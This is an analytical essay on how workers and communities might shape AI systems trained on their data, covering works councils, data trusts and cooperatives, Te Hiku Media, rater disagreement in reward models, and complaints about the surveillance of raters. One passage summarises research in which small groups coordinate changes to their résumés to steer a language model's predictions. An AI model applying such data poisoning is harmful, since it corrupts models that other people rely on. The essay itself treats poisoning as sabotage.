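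That is an awkward finding for employers who claim that councils keep useful software out, and perhaps for some unions too. Burdin and colleagues explain it with a model of an employer who can't fully see how hard someone works. In the model, a worker loses her job if her output is low and the employer notices that she has been slacking:

P(dismissal) = (1 − π) × μ

Here π is the probability that her output is high, which rises with her effort, and μ is the probability that the employer notices. Suppose π is 80%. If monitoring software raises μ from 30% to 90%, her risk of dismissal goes from 6% to 18%, and she has a strong reason to work harder. But the software also makes her resent her employer, so that every bit of effort costs her more. (The percentages are invented.)

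Representatives weaken both effects. An agreement that restricts the use of the data for dismissals might bring μ down to 50% and her risk to 10%, which makes the software less valuable to the employer. The agreement also reduces her resentment, which makes the software more valuable. In theory, either change could matter more. The survey suggests that the reduced resentment does, so employers with representatives buy more monitoring.

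A call-center agent could see this as good news because she gets limits she can trust, or she could conclude that her representatives have made it easier for the company to monitor her. The data don't show which view is right. The survey question allowed only a yes or no, so a company that looks at team averages and one that ranks individuals could both have answered yes. Comparing workplaces near a size threshold also tells us little about companies with thousands of staff, and other legal duties may begin at the same size, which could also affect the results. The survey dates from 2019, before language models could score every call against a list of 50 questions.

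The other research that Burdin and colleagues review has mixed findings. One German study found that works councils reduce the use of digital technology, except in plants where many people do physically demanding work. Another found that they make formal performance appraisals more common and increase job satisfaction. It is reasonable to think that councils often allow monitoring under certain conditions, but the large surveys don't cover how good those conditions are.

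### What nobody has measured

None of these researchers tested whether an evaluator that workers helped design makes fewer mistakes than one the employer designed alone, and no published study seems to have done so. This is a serious gap, because the argument that workers know things the records leave out implies that their input should make an evaluator more accurate. If agents know why a call went quiet for forty seconds, a scorer built with their help should wrongly flag fewer such calls. It might also miss more bad calls if the agents had bargained for leniency.

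The telecoms company could test this with fairly little work. It would write one list of criteria on its own, negotiate a second with its agents, and run a scorer based on each list on the same 10,000 calls. Only the calls on which the scorers disagreed would need review, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. If they disagreed on 300 calls, reviewers who didn't know which scorer had flagged which call could listen to all of them in about fifty hours, at ten minutes a call. This would show which scorer was right more often, but not how often both were wrong.

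The harder part is deciding what "right" means, because the company and the agents disagree about that. Reviewers who used the company's list would favour the company's scorer. One option is to use a measure that neither list contains, such as whether the customer rang again within a week about the same problem. That would test how well each scorer recognises a solved problem, but not how well it judges politeness or pressure to sell. For those, the company and the agents would have to agree on the reviewers.

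Cost is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Researchers don't have the recordings that companies hold, and an employer may not want to publish a count of wrong flags that agents could quote when they dispute a warning. A council that negotiates a pilot could make the comparison a condition. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung project behind the idea of a specification dialogue also provides for trials in offices and production. Those trials would be a good place to compare software designed with and without the dialogue.

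The evidence also doesn't show how long the limits last. LogisticsCorp's agreement forbids real-time tracking that its software can do, but the researchers were on site for two days in 2022, and they would have to return to check whether the company still keeps to the agreement. The evidence also leaves out customers, who would be badly served by a scorer that agents like but that overlooks bad advice.

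All of this research covers people who currently work for the employer that uses the software. It doesn't cover former agents, raters, or people at other firms whose calls a supplier used for training. To study the effects of involving these groups, researchers would first have to find someone who had tried it.

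## Data trusts, data cooperatives and collective refusal

A *data trust*, whose trustees manage people's data rights for them, could represent people a works council leaves out, such as former agents, raters and staff at other firms. They would qualify through their data, regardless of who employs them. Hardly any such trusts are operating, though, and an employer that already holds all the recordings has little reason to negotiate with one.

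### How a data trust works

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed using trusts, a legal arrangement from medieval England, for personal data. A crusader might sign over his land to a friend for safekeeping and return to find that the ordinary courts couldn't make the friend give it back. A separate court began to enforce such promises, and lawyers still use trusts for family money and pension funds.

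Members put their rights over their data into the trust. Under the GDPR, an agent can ask for a copy of her data, have some of it deleted and, in some cases, move it to another organisation. She and hundreds of others would let the trustees exercise these rights, while the recordings stayed on the telecoms company's servers. Lawyers writing for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, argued that data isn't property, so nobody can hold it in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust always holds a right, and that even money in a trust's bank account is only a right to demand payment from the bank.

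The trustees of a data trust must be independent, and they owe the members undivided loyalty, which is stricter than a duty to take reasonable care. They may draw a salary but can't otherwise profit from the trust. If a member sues, the trustees have to prove that they acted in the members' interest. These rules exclude a telecoms company as a trustee, because it also has to earn a return for its shareholders. Delacroix and Lawrence compare a company in that position to a doctor who holds shares in the drugs she prescribes.

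The founding terms determine what the trustees may license or refuse. A trust for call-centre agents might allow training for coaching software, charge for any model that the company sells to other firms, and forbid training on tone of voice. The terms can also require the trustees to consult members before each decision, or let them decide alone. According to Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, trusts may be most useful where many people supply the data and disagree about its use, so members need to know in advance how the trustees will settle disagreements.

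A member who dislikes the terms can switch to another trust. Her old trustees would have the data deleted where it is in use, and the new ones would license it on other terms. Recorded calls complicate this because each also contains a customer's data. Delacroix and Lawrence leave each trust to decide what it owes a departing member. If a company has already trained a model on her calls, switching trusts raises the same problem as withdrawing consent on her own.

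Data trusts also need a change in the law. The GDPR lets people authorise a nonprofit to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but the provision doesn't mention the rights to access, move or delete data. In 2019 Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that people couldn't yet delegate those rights to trustees, though national laws could probably allow it. They also worried that only people who already think about their data would join, and considered enrolling everyone in a publicly funded default trust, much as employees are enrolled in a default pension fund.

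### Cooperatives, union pools and registered intermediaries

A *data cooperative* belongs to its members, who vote on its decisions or elect a board to make them. According to Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), written for the Global Partnership on AI, the Swiss health data cooperative MIDATA gives each member one vote, and members decide study by study whether to share their records. Voting can disadvantage minorities, since most call-centre agents in a cooperative could agree to license their call recordings to a supplier whose software mishears a few colleagues' accents. The trustees of a data trust would find that harder to justify, because they have to treat members impartially.

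A union could also pool its members' data. Unlike trustees, it can call a strike or bring up the call scorer in pay talks. Worker Info Exchange, a British nonprofit that helps app drivers obtain their records from platforms, comes close to such a pool. In 2021 it agreed that it was not a data trust, but it was looking into whether it could become one.

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 covers companies that connect people who have data with organisations that want it. It calls them data intermediation services and requires them to stay neutral. A neutral broker can make it easier for an agent to share her records on terms she likes, but its role is not to negotiate better terms for her.

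| | Who decides | What they owe the members | What they could do for call-centre agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Independent trustees, within the founding terms | Undivided loyalty, which a court can enforce | License or refuse the use of the agents' data rights |
| Data cooperative | Members or their elected board | Whatever cooperative law and the cooperative's rules require | Pool records that agents can collect, and share the income |
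| Union-run data pool | The union | Whatever labour law and the union's rules require | Compare records, support lawsuits and bargain over the scorer |
| EU-registered intermediary | The company that runs it | Neutrality, and acting in people's best interest when helping them use their rights | Pass data to approved users |

### What the pilots found

The best-known early trials of data trusts were three British government-funded pilots that the Open Data Institute (ODI) ran between December 2018 and March 2019. They examined whether a trust could help organisations share data. One pilot covered images and sound recordings for fighting the illegal wildlife trade, another covered food waste, and the third covered parking, electric car charging and heating in the London borough of Greenwich. The ODI found "huge demand" for data trusts and concluded that they suit cases where the parties' interests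 conflict, because trustees have binding responsibilities.

Demand for data trusts came largely from organisations that wanted a safe way to share data. The four-month pilots left enough time to design a trust but hardly any to run one, and the wildlife partners were still looking for money to set theirs up when the pilots ended. Nobody tested whether trustees could win concessions from a company that would rather not deal with them.

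The Data Trusts Initiative, which grew out of Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal, returned to the idea of people pooling their own rights. It announced pilots in 2022, and Gardner (2022) describes one for the fishing town of Brixham in Devon and another for a Scottish study of pregnancy and child development. A third, on family doctors' records, joined them. In July 2023 the Scottish team published an account of the opportunities and challenges for such a trust, according to the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs*. None of the three seems to have reported since then that it licenses members' data or refuses its use on their behalf.

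Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in Colorado in 2019, got further and is more relevant to work. Platforms such as Uber hold detailed records of every trip, while drivers see only fragments, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* explains. Members shared their trip data through an app that helped them work out when and where they earned most. The cooperative sold combined, anonymous data to city transport agencies. Workers held at least 51% of board seats and were entitled to at least 51% of the profits. Members could withdraw their consent and request deletion by email.

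The cooperative appears to have stopped operating, or nearly so. By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed it in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and gave its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. In 2021 its only income came from selling data to public authorities, and a few transport agencies are a small market. It had also planned on membership fees and investment. The cooperative never had anything that Uber needed, so we can't tell from its record whether drivers could use pooled data to change how a platform rates them.

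Money was a problem for the whole field. The Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute surveyed 45 people who ran or studied such projects. Most projects relied on grants, public money or private investment, and half had 1,000 members or fewer. Only one respondent had looked into trust law. Some experts, impatient for a working example, called the idea "somewhat of a fantasy".

### The EU's rules on intermediaries

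The Data Governance Act currently requires intermediaries to notify a national authority before they start work. The proposed Digital Omnibus would make registration voluntary. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only registered companies could then call themselves intermediaries "recognised in the Union". The proposal would also merge the Act into the Data Act.

The European Commission expects voluntary labels to save small companies time and money. *Data Intermediation Services*, a guide by the software supplier SealMetrics and so a weak source, reports 27 registered providers, where officials had expected 100 to 150. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the change could turn the label into little more than a name. EDRi has a point, because a company could offer people much the same service without registering or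 taking on the duties that come with registration. But compulsory registration can't protect many people if hardly any companies register.

Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Final talks can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A parliamentary draft from June adds new rules on intermediaries, so the result may differ from the Commission's version. The current rules apply in the meantime. A union that wanted to run a data pool might face less paperwork under the new rules, but neither set of rules gives it access to an employer's recordings.

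### Why pooling creates bargaining power

Suppose 1,000 agents contribute equally to a call scorer. Some of its mistakes are unavoidable, because even careful listeners would disagree about the call. The rest, its excess error, shrinks as the company adds data. A common rule of thumb is that it falls with the square root of the amount:

excess error = c / √n

Here n is the number of contributors and c is a constant. If one of 1,000 agents leaves, the excess error rises by a factor of √(1,000/999), or about 0.05%. If 300 leave, it rises by a factor of √(1,000/700), or about 20%. That is more than 300 times the effect of one departure (15%), because each departure raises the error slightly more than the one before.

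The effect looks smaller when measured in hours of work. In an invented example, the scorer misjudges 8% of calls, and five of those eight percentage points are unavoidable. Over 10,000 calls a month, one agent leaving adds about one mistake every seven months. 300 agents leaving adds about 59 mistakes a month, which would take someone about ten hours to check at ten minutes a call. To avoid that, a company might agree to show agents the criteria, but it would hardly give them a veto.

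Many models would be even less sensitive to losing contributors. If excess error fell with the tenth root of the amount of data, as it roughly might for a large language model, losing 300 contributors would raise that error by less than 4%.

The company loses just as much when 300 agents refuse separately as when they refuse together. But agents who refuse separately can't offer anything in return for a better scorer, because none of them can promise that the others will stop refusing. Trustees who hold everyone's rights can make that promise, so the company can make a deal with them.

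It also matters who leaves. If 50 of the 1,000 agents take all the calls in Welsh, their departure raises the overall excess error by only 2.6%, but the company can no longer train a scorer that works in Welsh. A small group with data that nobody else can supply may therefore win more from the company than a large group of ordinary contributors. A trust of 1,000 chatbot users would have little leverage if the company has a million other users, because their joint departure would matter as little as that of one agent in 1,000.

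Nicholas Vincent and colleagues call this kind of influence *data leverage*. Their 2021 framework, *Data Leverage*, covers withholding or deleting data, supplying misleading data, and giving data to a competitor. In an earlier simulation of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, Vincent, Hecht and Sen found that "data strikes" could be effective but involved trade-offs for the organisers. One likely drawback for agents is that a scorer trained without their calls would judge them less accurately.

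Refusal can also work when losing the data would barely affect accuracy. In May 2021 the National Health Service announced a new system for sharing family doctors' records in England, covering about 55 million people, and treated patients as having agreed unless they opted out. More than a million soon opted out. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, which came out of the pilot on family doctors' records, reports that officials paused the system and began consulting the public. By the square-root rule, losing about 2% of the records would have raised the excess error by only about 1%. Officials were probably responding to public anger and the risk of further opt-outs. An employer may find those pressures easier to ignore than a government does.

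Groups can also influence a model by changing their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a language model that predicted people's skills from tens of thousands of résumés on a freelancing platform. A group made the same small change to their résumés so that the model would learn to link it to a label they chose. In more than 2,000 training runs, very small groups could steer the predictions. The paper's theory suggests that the rarer the change is in everyone else's data, the smaller the group can be.

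Poisoning data gives a few people much more power than withholding it does, but it is a poor substitute for negotiating. The company doesn't know that anyone has made a demand, and the mistakes deliberately introduced into the model may harm other people. Poisoning the data for a hospital's safety monitor would be sabotage. Trustees could hardly defend poisoning in court either, because they have a duty to act prudently.

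### When the employer holds the logs

Drivers could build the Driver's Seat cooperative because their phones gave them their own copy of the data. A call-centre agent works on her employer's phone system, and recording the calls herself would probably violate her contract and the customers' privacy. The company has the only copy, so the trustees of a data trust would have nothing to withhold unless a law or a contract gave the agents rights in the data.

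Privacy law gives data trusts and cooperatives less power than it seems to. The right to move data covers only data that a person has provided and that an organisation processes on the basis of consent or a contract. Employers mostly rely on legitimate interest instead, so they don't need workers' consent, and workers can't use the right that a trust needs most. The right to deletion has an exception for overriding legitimate interests. Workers can still get a copy of their data, which lets them compare their scores but doesn't stop the company from using the recordings.

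Workers have gained a lot from that right. Six Uber drivers used it to ask how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used their ratings. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that in 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose some of this information. In a related case, four drivers contested the closure of their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. In three of the four cases, Uber could not show that a person had meaningfully reviewed the decision. In Italy, a platform worker used an access request to gather evidence that later helped him win recognition as an employee.

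The Digital Omnibus could make such requests easier to refuse. Turki reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which found that an employer could object that a worker wanted the data for a purpose other than data protection, such as a dispute over dismissal. The German employers' federation BDA wants a more clearly defined right of access, which it says would prevent abuse while protecting employees (BDA's *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026)). Some requests are probably meant mainly to pressure an employer. But a dispute is often the reason an agent wants to know why her score fell, and a rule that excluded disputes would leave her without the data when she needed it. The Parliament's June draft largely keeps the existing safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

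A contract could help a data trust more than privacy law does. A German works council negotiating an agreement on call recording could insist that the company train models on the recordings only under a licence from a trust, though it is unsettled whether a conciliation board could impose that clause. The council could instead keep the right to refuse for itself, but a trust would be worth the trouble if it also covered former agents, or agents at the fifty firms whose recordings a supplier combines. A union might set up one trust for the whole sector, so that the supplier couldn't avoid its terms by turning to a firm with no council.

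Trustees could influence the criteria only through the terms of the licence. They might license the calls on condition that the scorer ignores tone of voice, that the company counts wrong flags separately for each accent, and that nobody loses a job because of a score alone. A licence that expires after two years would give them a chance to renegotiate. They would also need a right to inspect the scorer to check whether the company was keeping its promises. If the company sold the scorer, the licence would not bind the buyer unless the buyer's contract repeated the terms.

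The trustees' loyalty to members creates a further difficulty, because the people who supply the calls may not be the people the scorer assesses. Trustees acting for former agents might accept a high price for a licence that harms future recruits. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a way round this when they describe someone placing her genome in a trust for the benefit of her children. Agents could likewise put their rights into a trust that benefits everyone the scorer will assess. The trustees would then have to turn down a lucrative licence that harmed recruits, although few people may want to join a trust that isn't meant to benefit them.

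None of these terms would bind an employer that can build or buy a scorer without its agents' recordings.

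## Community control of datasets and the raters behind reward models

Unlike the call-centre agents, Te Hiku Media has its own copy of its recordings. The broadcaster was founded in 1990 in the far north of New Zealand and belongs to five Māori tribes. Anyone who wants to train a model on its archive has to ask, so it can set terms that a data trust for agents would have to negotiate for and might not get.

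### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku's own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, describes a meeting in May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers decided that Te Hiku's purpose was to pass on the Māori of their region as a living language. Te Hiku later digitised thousands of hours of old broadcasts, but transcribing them by hand took too long, so in 2018 it obtained public money to teach computers Māori.

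Te Hiku needed many voices to train its Māori speech recogniser. According to NVIDIA's post *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, it first explained the plan to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud, then invited everyone else to join in. Within ten days, more than 2,500 people had signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech. *Power to the People* (2022), a paper on participation in AI, adds that Māori people also annotated the recordings. Te Hiku's language specialists help its engineers work out why the recogniser makes mistakes, so people who know the language influence the model's development as well as the data collection.

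Each reader agreed individually, much as an agent might agree to the use of her calls. But in the readers' case, the elders had already settled the purpose, and the readers could learn it before they recorded anything.

Te Hiku publishes its terms as the Kaitiakitanga License. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku considers itself the caretaker of the recordings rather than their owner. It manages the data and decides each request for access under Māori custom, and any benefit has to go back to the people the data came from. The terms also cover tools that anyone makes from the data, so they go further than an agent's right to withdraw consent, which removes her recordings but leaves the finished scorer in use. Te Hiku doesn't release the data openly because it thinks most Māori lack the means to profit from open technology and outsiders would gain the most.

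Some outsiders accept these terms. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes how researchers consulted Te Hiku while building a collection of speech that switches between the two languages, and put all of it under the licence. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside bodies. Te Hiku publicly opposed Lionbridge, an American language-services company that wanted Māori speech without such conditions. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on data ethics, praises Te Hiku's work but points out that it had a conflict of interest in speaking out, presumably because it builds Māori speech tools itself.

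A community can refuse a company's request for data, but the company may train on the community's speech without asking. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that covers Māori and was trained on audio from the web. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation do this. Te Hiku's licence binds only people who get data from Te Hiku, so it doesn't cover Māori speech collected elsewhere.

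It is also unclear who the community is. About 84% of the members of Te Hiku's tribes live outside the region, and other tribes speak other dialects. Te Taka Keegan's team at the University of Waikato made a synthetic voice in one of those dialects. The university's *A voice for the future* explains that the team recorded a local authority on the language speaking thousands of sentences. Keegan isn't releasing the model publicly. According to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he thinks guardianship should not stay with the university and is discussing it with the speaker's three tribes. A company has donated a year of web hosting and computing power, after which whoever controls the voice will have to pay to run it.

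These models don't judge anyone's conduct, but a call scorer needs a speech recogniser before it can score a call. According to the same article, Te Hiku's recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. If those figures count words, the error rate in transcripts would be more than twice as high for an agent who switches languages as for a colleague who speaks only Māori. Te Hiku could require a call centre to measure and allow for this difference before using its recogniser, though the call centre could avoid that condition by using Whisper instead.

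### Masakhane and BigScience

Masakhane, a network of volunteers who build language technology for African languages, made the opposite choice about access. Its members decide what to collect, and people without formal training in the field can take part. For *MasakhaNER* (2021), Adelani, Abbott and colleagues had speakers of ten African languages mark dates and the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, but the categories came from guidelines written for an American evaluation exercise in the 1990s. Anyone can download the dataset for non-commercial use without asking Masakhane.

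Masakhane has as good a reason to share data openly as Te Hiku has to refuse. African languages have been missing from software partly because researchers couldn't find data, and a licence that requires permission for every use would prolong the shortage. But a company with more computing power can do more with open data than the volunteers can, and Masakhane has no say in what the company builds.

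BigScience, a project that the AI company Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022, tried to plan for both control of data and access to it. More than a thousand researchers joined it to train BLOOM, an open language model. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) proposed leaving data with hosts in different countries. Custodians would agree terms with the people who hold rights in the text, and an international organisation with representatives from every group would set common rules.

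To train BLOOM itself on a French supercomputer, the researchers gathered the text into one collection. Community members chose the sources for about 62% of it, and the rest came from a web crawl that speakers of the languages helped to filter. Outsiders can apply for parts of the collection if they accept the project's ethical charter. The international organisation seems never to have started work. In any case, the people who chose the sources were mostly researchers who spoke the languages, not the people who had written the text.

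| | What to collect | Labels | Access | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku, for a purpose that elders agreed | Māori speakers | Te Hiku decides on each request | Must benefit Māori, and the terms cover tools |
| *MasakhaNER* | Volunteer researchers | Speakers, using older American categories | Open to all | Non-commercial |
| BigScience | Volunteers chose the sources for about 62% | None | Applicants who accept the charter | The charter, plus limits on harmful uses of BLOOM |

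Of the three, only Te Hiku can refuse an outsider because of what the outsider plans to build. It has this power because it had an archive, a governing body and the trust of its speakers before any AI company was interested.

### Volunteer moderators and other reluctant contributors

Most people whose words train AI have no such organisation. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Among them they identified the "reluctant data contributor", someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if informed and given the choice.

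Sabrina (a pseudonym) moderates an online community without pay. Her decisions about which posts break the rules influence what is left for a language model to learn from, and a company could also use them as labels for a monitor. As a researcher, Sabrina knows that AI companies train on her platform, and she describes herself as "a reluctant participant in this". She thinks most of her fellow moderators haven't considered it. She can refuse only by leaving a community she cares about, so her staying is weak evidence that she agrees.

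Fiona worked under contract as a paid moderator, but she didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. At her interview, the company showed her samples and told her the job might be "slightly challenging". She then had to moderate gruesome videos from the war in her home country. By contrast, Falen, a clinician who annotates therapy sessions for a mental health company, can turn down a session that is too distressing and get another without giving up the job. She was glad to take part. She has no say in the labels, though, so the arrangement isn't codetermination.

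Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so their interviewees were probably better informed and more critical than most contributors. The interviews are not evidence of how common reluctance is, but they do show that people who understand what is happening may still have no way to refuse except by quitting.

Moderators have also tried collective refusal, temporarily closing more than 8,000 Reddit forums to the public in June 2023. Ajmani and colleagues describe this as a protest against Reddit's dealings with AI companies, though the immediate cause was new charges for data access that threatened apps many moderators relied on. Reddit kept the charges and warned moderators that it could replace them. It also still held the posts, and in 2024 it licensed its content to Google and OpenAI.

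### What happens when raters disagree

Raters are paid, and they usually know that they are training a model. But they mostly follow guidelines they didn't write, and the ratings of a minority can have no visible effect on the finished system.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for feedback on a short story. Answer X is gentle and answer Y is blunt. 60% of raters always prefer X and 40% always prefer Y. Under the usual formula for reward models, the scores fit best when the predicted chance of choosing X is also 60%, which gives

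r(X) − r(Y) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

If 60% of raters prefer answer X and 40% prefer answer Y, the reward model scores X slightly higher than Y. The small gap reflects the 40%, but a chatbot trained only to score as high as possible will give X every time, just as it would if 51% or 90% of raters preferred X. The raters who prefer Y did as much work as the others, but the chatbot never gives their answer, so people can supply data without having a say in what the chatbot does.

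In practice, developers also penalise a chatbot for moving too far from the version they started with. If that version gave X and Y equally often, the trained chatbot gives them in these proportions:

odds of X to Y = 1.5^(1/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. When β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot gives the blunt answer 40% of the time, which matches the raters. When β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it gives the blunt answer less than 2% of the time. Developers generally prefer a small β, because a heavy penalty also holds the chatbot back on questions where raters agree. Even when β is 1, the chatbot is blunt at random rather than specifically with people who like bluntness.

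The gap would be 0.41 whether raters were split into two firm camps, with six in ten preferring X, or had no firm views and each picked X six times in ten. Always answering X would do little harm in the second case, but in the first it would give two people in five an answer they don't want. Simple comparisons also don't record how much people mind getting the answer they didn't choose.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined datasets in which several people had judged the same pair of answers. Most disagreements came from causes such as vague requests or differing tastes in style, rather than careless mistakes. Standard reward models did not distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow majority.

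### Ways to keep disagreement visible

A developer can keep each rater's judgements separate and decide later how to combine them. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jury Learning* with online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Their model learned to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. Whoever runs the system then chooses a jury, for instance one with more women and Black raters if those groups receive most of the abuse, and the model combines the jurors' predicted ratings into a verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

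If the company used a jury for the call scorer, it would have to state how many jurors were agents, how many were supervisors, and whether seven votes out of twelve were enough to fail a call. A works council could bargain over those numbers more easily than over a model's weights. But somebody else picks the jurors, and the model predicts their votes, possibly years after they stopped rating. The jurors never meet, hear each other's reasons or get a chance to change their minds.

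*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who the raters are. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, on topics they chose, and scored the answers. Researchers can therefore check whether a model that does well overall does badly with one group. The models' ranking depended partly on who rated them.

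In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Raters can't express a disagreement if both answers take the same view. If people who prefer blunt replies have to choose between two gentle ones, the data will make it look as if everyone prefers gentle replies. Prompting a model to write contrasting answers made it easier to learn what different groups wanted, and the researchers used this method to collect and publish almost 200,000 comparisons.

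All three approaches require a record of who gave which rating. That record makes a rater with unusual views easier to identify, which is a risk if her employer can see it. The approaches also leave the final decision to the developer, who may study in detail where raters disagree and still train the chatbot to please the majority. Raters would need a say in how the company combines their judgements, or at least in the guidelines, unless the company settles these matters through a wider process, such as asking the public about its AI rulebook.

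### Outlier and the monitoring of raters

Raters are also monitored while they work. Scale AI, an American company 49% owned by Meta, runs Outlier, a website where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbots' answers. On 27 October 2026 noyb, the Austrian privacy group that had criticised Meta's tracking of its own staff, filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual workers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports more than 900,000 freelancers and lists Meta, OpenAI and Google among the customers.

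*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each complaint has the same three parts. The first alleges that Outlier tracks people with advertising and analytics tools while they work and passes details to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The second concerns repeated face scans by the identity verification company Persona. The third alleges that Scale AI never answered workers' requests for their own data. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, mentions up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that it could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session.

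No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says it discloses its practices and requires contributors to consent to them. That defence may not help much under the GDPR, because although Outlier's freelancers aren't employees, their consent is hardly freer than an employee's if they have to accept the checks to earn money. Failing to answer raters' requests for their records would be at least as serious, because a rater without her records can't find out how the platform assesses her.

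The complaints went to regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four could reach different conclusions. noyb also wants them to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, which affects the models as well as the raters because it determines whose judgements the models learn from.

One freelancer's account suggests how monitoring could affect those judgements. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) writes that an unnamed AI training platform made him install software that scored his productivity, apparently by how much he moved his mouse. He risked losing access to work if his score fell below 65%. He got into the habit of moving the mouse while he read, and stopped taking tasks that involved long texts or videos. Nobody has verified his story. If it is typical, productivity scoring is steering careful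 readers away from the tasks that need them most, and the reward model is trained on the judgements of the raters who remain.

Raters who can be suspended without a specific reason are unlikely to argue about guidelines. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a data worker in India who spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers for Outlier. The company then suspended his account for an unspecified breach of policy and, he says, paid him nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. In Tech Policy Press' *data work is too secretive big tech should be held accountable*, Scale AI's general reply to such criticism is that platforms let people earn money while choosing when and how much they work. That flexibility benefits someone with another job, but it doesn't explain why a rater can't find out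 which rule they broke.

Some platforms also make it harder for workers to act together. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, cites a 2024 report that a platform supplying Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency GIZ, finds that data workers are concentrated in countries with high youth unemployment and weak regulation, where a company can easily replace anyone who complains.

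Data workers in Nairobi have founded the Data Labelers Association. In the United States, raters who assessed Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union over pay and job security. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of them, and that internal documents suggested it was using raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically. To influence that decision, the raters would have needed a say in how their judgements could be used as well as in their pay.

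The Platform Work Directive may make it easier for European raters to organise, because it requires platforms to give workers, including the self-employed, a private channel for contacting each other and their representatives. Raters who work alone from home and may never learn a colleague's name would need such a channel before they could agree on any demand about the guidelines.

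## From agreed rules to alignment targets

If raters or call-centre agents gain a say and agree on what they want, someone still has to turn their agreement into a specification and decide how much of an AI system's alignment target it should determine. The target can come from preferences that a developer infers from people's records, rules that the developer or an employer writes, or norms that the people affected negotiate.

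Consent and data trusts mainly affect inferred preferences, because they control which records a developer may learn from. Consultation lets people comment on rules that others set. Codetermination and community control, such as Te Hiku Media's, let people negotiate norms with some power to refuse.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that each AI system should follow standards that suit its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. A call scorer and a general chatbot would then have different standards, and people would not need to agree on what is good in general.

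### Preferences inferred from records

Records contain examples of skills that nobody has described. An experienced agent knows when to stop explaining a bill to an anxious caller. She would struggle to state this as a rule, but her calls contain hundreds of examples. A company's records also include the work of agents who would never speak up at a meeting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily weigh comfort against cost.

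The trouble is that the agent took her calls under a target. The usual model of choice assumes that people mostly pick what they value more, with some random error. Suppose the company wants calls to last no more than nine minutes, and at nine minutes the agent can either end the call or let the customer finish. If the model allows for the target, the chance that she ends the call is

P(ends the call) = sigmoid(v + q)

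Here v is how strongly she favours ending the call for her own reasons, and q is how strongly the target pushes her to end it. If she ends 80% of such calls, v + q must be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A developer who ignores the target sets q to 0 and concludes that she believes in short calls. But if q is 2, then v is −0.61, and without the target she would end only 35% of the calls. Both readings fit her records equally well. A million more calls under the same target wouldn't show which is right, but a month without the target might.

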